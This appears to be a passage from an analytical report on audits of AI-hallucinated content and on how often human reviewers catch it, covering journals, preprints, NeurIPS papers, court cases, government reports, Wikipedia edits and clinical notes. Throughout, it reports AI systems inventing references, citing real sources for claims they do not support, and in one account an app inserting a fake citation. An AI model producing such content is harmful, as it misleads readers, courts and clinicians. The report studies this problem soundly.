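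At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 percent of the affected papers, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026). This is weak evidence that publishers ignore known errors, because the rate of affected papers was highest in the last months of the audit. Many of the papers were therefore new, and their publishers may not have known about the problem. Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that it sends manuscripts back to their authors if some references are doubtful and usually rejects them if more than a small proportion are (*One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis*, 2026). PLOS said it was exploring automatic screening.

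Some of the 4,046 references are probably real. Only 91 percent of the system's "fabricated" verdicts were correct, so about 360 may be wrong. The researchers had validated their AI method on 500 records. Ella Flemyng of Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about the method.

The audit also missed some fabricated references, but Topaz and colleagues did not measure how many. They excluded about 28.5 million references that had no PubMed identifier. A paper that does not exist has no identifier of its own, so fabrications may well be more common among the excluded references than among those they checked.

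A fabricated reference does not show that AI wrote the text. Topaz and colleagues mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts, as other possible causes. Two authors appeared together on 11 papers in one surgical journal, and those papers contained a total of 15 fabricated references.

The audit did not assess how much each paper's conclusions depended on its fabricated references. One paper on a urological operation had 18 fabricated references out of 30, but 91 percent of affected papers had only one or two. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, former editors of medical journals, argued that journals should retract every affected paper because authors are responsible for everything they sign. Topaz would retract a paper only if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, and otherwise correct it. His approach requires someone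 to read the paper, which the software did not do.

### A second audit with a much higher estimate

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from PubMed Central and three collections of preprints (papers posted before peer review). They searched for each title whether or not the reference had an identifier. Some real references fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers took as their baseline the failure rate from before language models were widely used, and attributed any later excess to hallucination.

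Zhao and colleagues estimated the excess at 0.27 percent of references in PubMed Central in August 2025. The *Lancet* figures for the end of 2025 work out at about 0.013 percent of the references checked, roughly a twentieth of that. The exclusion of references without identifiers probably explains much of the gap. But the PubMed Central estimate would be too high if authors had also started citing more real works that the databases do not cover.

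The excess was 0.21 percent on bioRxiv (biology preprints), 0.39 percent on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computing) and 1.91 percent on SSRN (mainly social sciences and law). The researchers estimated 146,932 hallucinated references across the four collections for 2025. Most appeared in small numbers across many papers. In biomedicine, the top tenth of journals by impact had markedly lower rates and the bottom tenth had higher rates, with no consistent trend in between.

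### Errors followed from preprint to publication

Preprints partly solve the problem of missing drafts, because the version from before peer review stays online. Zhao and colleagues took 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references and traced them to their published versions. The published versions still contained 85.3 percent of the preprints' hallucinated references, so authors, reviewers and editors together had removed about 15 percent.

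This is unusually direct evidence about review in practice, but 15 percent is only a rough estimate of the catch rate. Authors also delete references for other reasons, such as cutting a paragraph or meeting a length limit, so they probably removed some unmatched references without noticing a problem. The true catch rate could also be higher, because some unmatched references are real works that the databases lack, and nobody had a reason to remove those. The comparison also leaves out papers that journals rejected, perhaps because of their references.

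The researchers also studied moderation on arXiv, where volunteers and automated tools screen submissions before they appear. They estimated that 78.8 percent of nonexistent references got through. Among 30,981 rejected manuscripts, the share of references that were hallucinated reached 2.2 percent by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults. Like the *BMJ* reviewers, they seem better at recognising a poor paper than at finding its individual errors.

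Co-authors may catch some of these errors before submission. Zhao and colleagues found that hallucination rates fell sharply as the number of authors rose. This could be because each extra author acts as another reviewer, but larger teams may also be more experienced or use AI differently.

Topaz gave CBS News a rare account of a fake citation being caught (*AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*). An AI app he used to polish a paper had inserted the citation, and it passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. An audit of the published paper would have found neither the fake citation nor any sign that several reviewers had missed it.

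### Invented references at computing conferences

The AI conference NeurIPS accepted 5,290 papers in 2025, each reviewed by three to five researchers. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, scanned 4,841 of them and had its staff check the references its software flagged. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) analysed the resulting list of 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1.1 percent of those scanned.

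Ansari classified 66 of the references as complete fabrications and 27 as mixtures of real and false details, such as real authors with a title they never wrote. Another four had a genuine identifier that led to a different paper. A reviewer who clicked one of those links and saw a real paper might have stopped checking. Ansari argues that the references fooled reviewers because each combined several kinds of deception.

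It is more likely that reviewers did not check the references at all. Two of the listed references had author names that were obviously placeholders, "John Smith and Jane Doe" and "Firstname Lastname", and the second also had a note that its web address would be added later. In a survey for *GhostCite* (2026), a study of citations at AI and security conferences, 76.7 percent of reviewers said they do not thoroughly inspect references. This fits the evidence that readers seldom open citations.

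Other audits of computing papers have found similar rates. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026) covers conferences on language processing, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education.

| Papers | Share with an invented or invalid reference |
|---|---|
| NeurIPS, 2025 | 1.1% |
| AI and security conferences, 2020–2024 average | 0.89% |
| AI and security conferences, 2025 | 1.61% |
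| Language-processing conferences, 2024 | 0.28% |
| Language-processing conferences, 2025 | 2.59% |
| Computing education conference (SIGCSE TS), 2026 | 2.3% |

The audits define a bad reference differently, so small differences between rows mean little. The average for 2020 to 2024 includes years before ChatGPT, which suggests that some invalid references have nothing to do with AI.

Software checks alone would have produced much higher figures. In *GhostCite*, manual checks confirmed only 739 of 2,530 suspicious references as invalid. In *Testing Our Foundations*, most suspicious references had ordinary irregularities or were valid variants, and 30 were invented.

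İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17 percent of 5,514 references in AI survey papers were "phantoms" that could not be traced. But 78.5 percent of those phantoms were probably real papers whose details the software had garbled while extracting text from a PDF. Only 48 references, or 0.9 percent of the total, had no remotely similar title in the databases. A later version of the paper has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

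### Court filings

The opposing side usually has a strong reason to check a court filing, because it benefits from finding an invented case. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions in which a party relied on AI-hallucinated content. By 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026).

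Willison (2025) pointed out in a blog post that the database includes only cases in which a legal decision confirmed the problem. In each case, whoever filed the document missed the error and a judge or an opponent later caught it. The count leaves out errors that lawyers corrected before filing, that nobody noticed, or that no court mentioned in a decision. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings that used AI. Some of the growth in cases may come from judges and opponents looking harder for errors.

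Charlotin's database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, separately records fabricated authorities, false quotations and real cases that a filing misrepresents. His entry for *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case in which lawyers used ChatGPT for research, lists ten fabricated cases, one false quotation and seven misrepresented cases. The court fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000. Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford notes that Charlotin's categories also cover arguments based on decisions that a higher court has since overturned.

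Courts may catch a smaller share of misrepresented cases than of invented ones, because someone has to read the decisions to see the problem. If all the cases in a filing are real, the other side also has less reason to suspect AI.

### Four reports from governments and consultancies

Several people often have the chance to review a government or consultancy report, including those who wrote it, their managers and the client. In July 2025, Australia's employment department published a Deloitte report on the automated system that penalises welfare recipients. That October, the Associated Press reported that Chris Rudge, a law researcher at the University of Sydney, had noticed that the report credited a colleague with a book she had never written. The title was outside her field, so he suspected at once that AI had invented the book.

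Both Deloitte and the department could have found this error by searching for the book. Rudge noticed it without searching because he knew his colleague's work. Deloitte confirmed that some footnotes and references were wrong and returned part of its fee. Ansari puts the refund at A$98,000, a little over a fifth of the contract price of about A$440,000. A corrected version of the report disclosed the use of a language model.

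The department said the substance of the report and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, since a recommendation can rest on other evidence. But if removing a reference makes no difference to a conclusion, the reference may never have supported it. Someone has to compare each recommendation with the remaining evidence to find out whether it is sound, because replacing footnotes does not test that.

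South Africa's government withdrew a draft national policy on AI in which at least 6 of the 67 sources were invented. A report by ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, had 26 faulty footnotes out of 492. GPTZero found that only 5 of the 45 citations in a report by the consultancy KPMG were accurate.

These shares of 9, 5 and 89 percent are not directly comparable, because an inaccurate citation can be a real source with the wrong date, which is less serious than an invented one. GPTZero also has a commercial interest in finding such cases. All four reports became known because someone found a fault in them, so they do not show how common such faults are in official reports.

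The ENISA, South African and KPMG cases suggest that nobody made even a modest spot check. A reviewer who opened 50 of ENISA's footnotes at random would have had about a 94 percent chance of finding at least one faulty one. Checking ten of South Africa's 67 sources would have given about a 64 percent chance, and checking almost any citation in the KPMG report would have been enough. Spot checks are much less useful when a document has only one invented reference. Checking ten references out of 50 would find it only 20 percent of the time, and most of the affected biomedical and NeurIPS papers had only one or two.

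### Real sources that do not support the text

Audits that search for cited titles miss the error that probably matters most to a reviewer, a real source cited for a claim it doesn't support. Zhao and colleagues consider this error more common than nonexistent titles and harder to detect. Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that inaccurate or biased citations are the "bigger and more important problem".

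People made this kind of error long before they used language models. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a paper on software for checking manuscripts, cites a 2017 review by Mogull that pooled 15 studies and found that about 14.5 percent of citations misreported their source (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 18.6 percent). Most of these were major errors, in which the source contradicted the claim, failed to support it or was unrelated to it. The 14.5 percent rate is over 50 times the rate of nonexistent references that Zhao and colleagues found in PubMed Central. The two figures come from different papers and methods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that nonexistent references are only a small part of the problem.

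Auditors have rarely checked whether cited sources support the claims in published AI-assisted text, because doing so requires reading the sources. Wiki Education, an organisation that helps students and others write Wikipedia articles, did this in 2025. The AI detector Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 articles by Wiki Education participants as AI-written, and about half of the organisation's staff spent a month reviewing them. Most of the flagged articles cited real, relevant sources, but Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that more than two thirds failed verification because the cited source did not contain the information. In most of the flagged articles, nearly every cited sentence failed.

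Most of the edits that the staff later reverted had looked acceptable on a quick read.

But these results do not give a general rate of unsupported content in reviewed AI text. Many of the writers were new to Wikipedia, where new articles can appear without anyone checking them against their sources. Students presumably misreport some sources in articles they write themselves, too, and the staff did not report checking similar articles that the detector had not flagged, so it's unclear how much worse the AI-written ones were.

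A reviewer also cannot judge the citations by the quality of the rest of the text. *OpenBioRQ*, the test of AI answers to biomedical questions, found no detectable association between citing the wrong paper and whether the answer was otherwise well grounded. AI judges found that only about 37 percent of real citations fully supported the claim, and 47 percent supported part of it. Nobody had reviewed those answers, so the figures show how often a reviewer would face such citations, but not how often they would pass review.

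Wiki Education has since changed its peer review. Its *Generative AI and Wikipedia* describes an exercise in which participants take a passage that the detector flagged, read the cited source and try to verify the claim. The organisation has not yet reported whether participants now catch more errors.

### What clinicians change in AI-drafted notes

Hospitals sometimes keep both the AI draft and the final note, so researchers can study successful reviews as well as failures. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared the drafts and final versions of 200 notes by 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. Two commercial systems had written the drafts from recorded conversations between clinicians and patients. The researchers used software to find every changed word, then grouped the changes into 713 edits and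 classified each by its content.

| What the edit concerned | Share of edits |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |

An edit could belong to several categories. The coders agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.57), so the exact shares are uncertain.

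Some edits look very much like caught errors. One clinician changed a hospitalisation to an emergency department visit. Another replaced a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles, with a suspected drug reaction after a negative test. Clinicians also changed "due to" to "likely due to", the kind of correction an unsupported causal conclusion needs.

However, an edit does not prove that the clinician caught an error. Changing "cramping" to "cramping at night" adds a detail, but the draft may have been correct without it. A clinician who deletes "EEG not done" may have spotted a mistake or may just consider the line unnecessary. Clinicians can also replace a correct statement with a wrong one. Guo and colleagues had no access to the recordings and did not verify the drafts or the edits, so they could not tell these cases apart.

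The sample also included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it doesn't show how often they signed a draft unchanged or whether those drafts were sound.

Even if every edit were a correct repair, the study would not give a catch rate, because nobody counted the errors that remained. Clinicians made 29 edits that changed a statement's degree of certainty. If each edit fixed one statement that was too certain or too hesitant, the clinicians caught 97 percent of such statements if the drafts contained 30, but fewer than 10 percent if they contained 300. Someone would have to compare the final notes with the recordings to estimate the actual rate.
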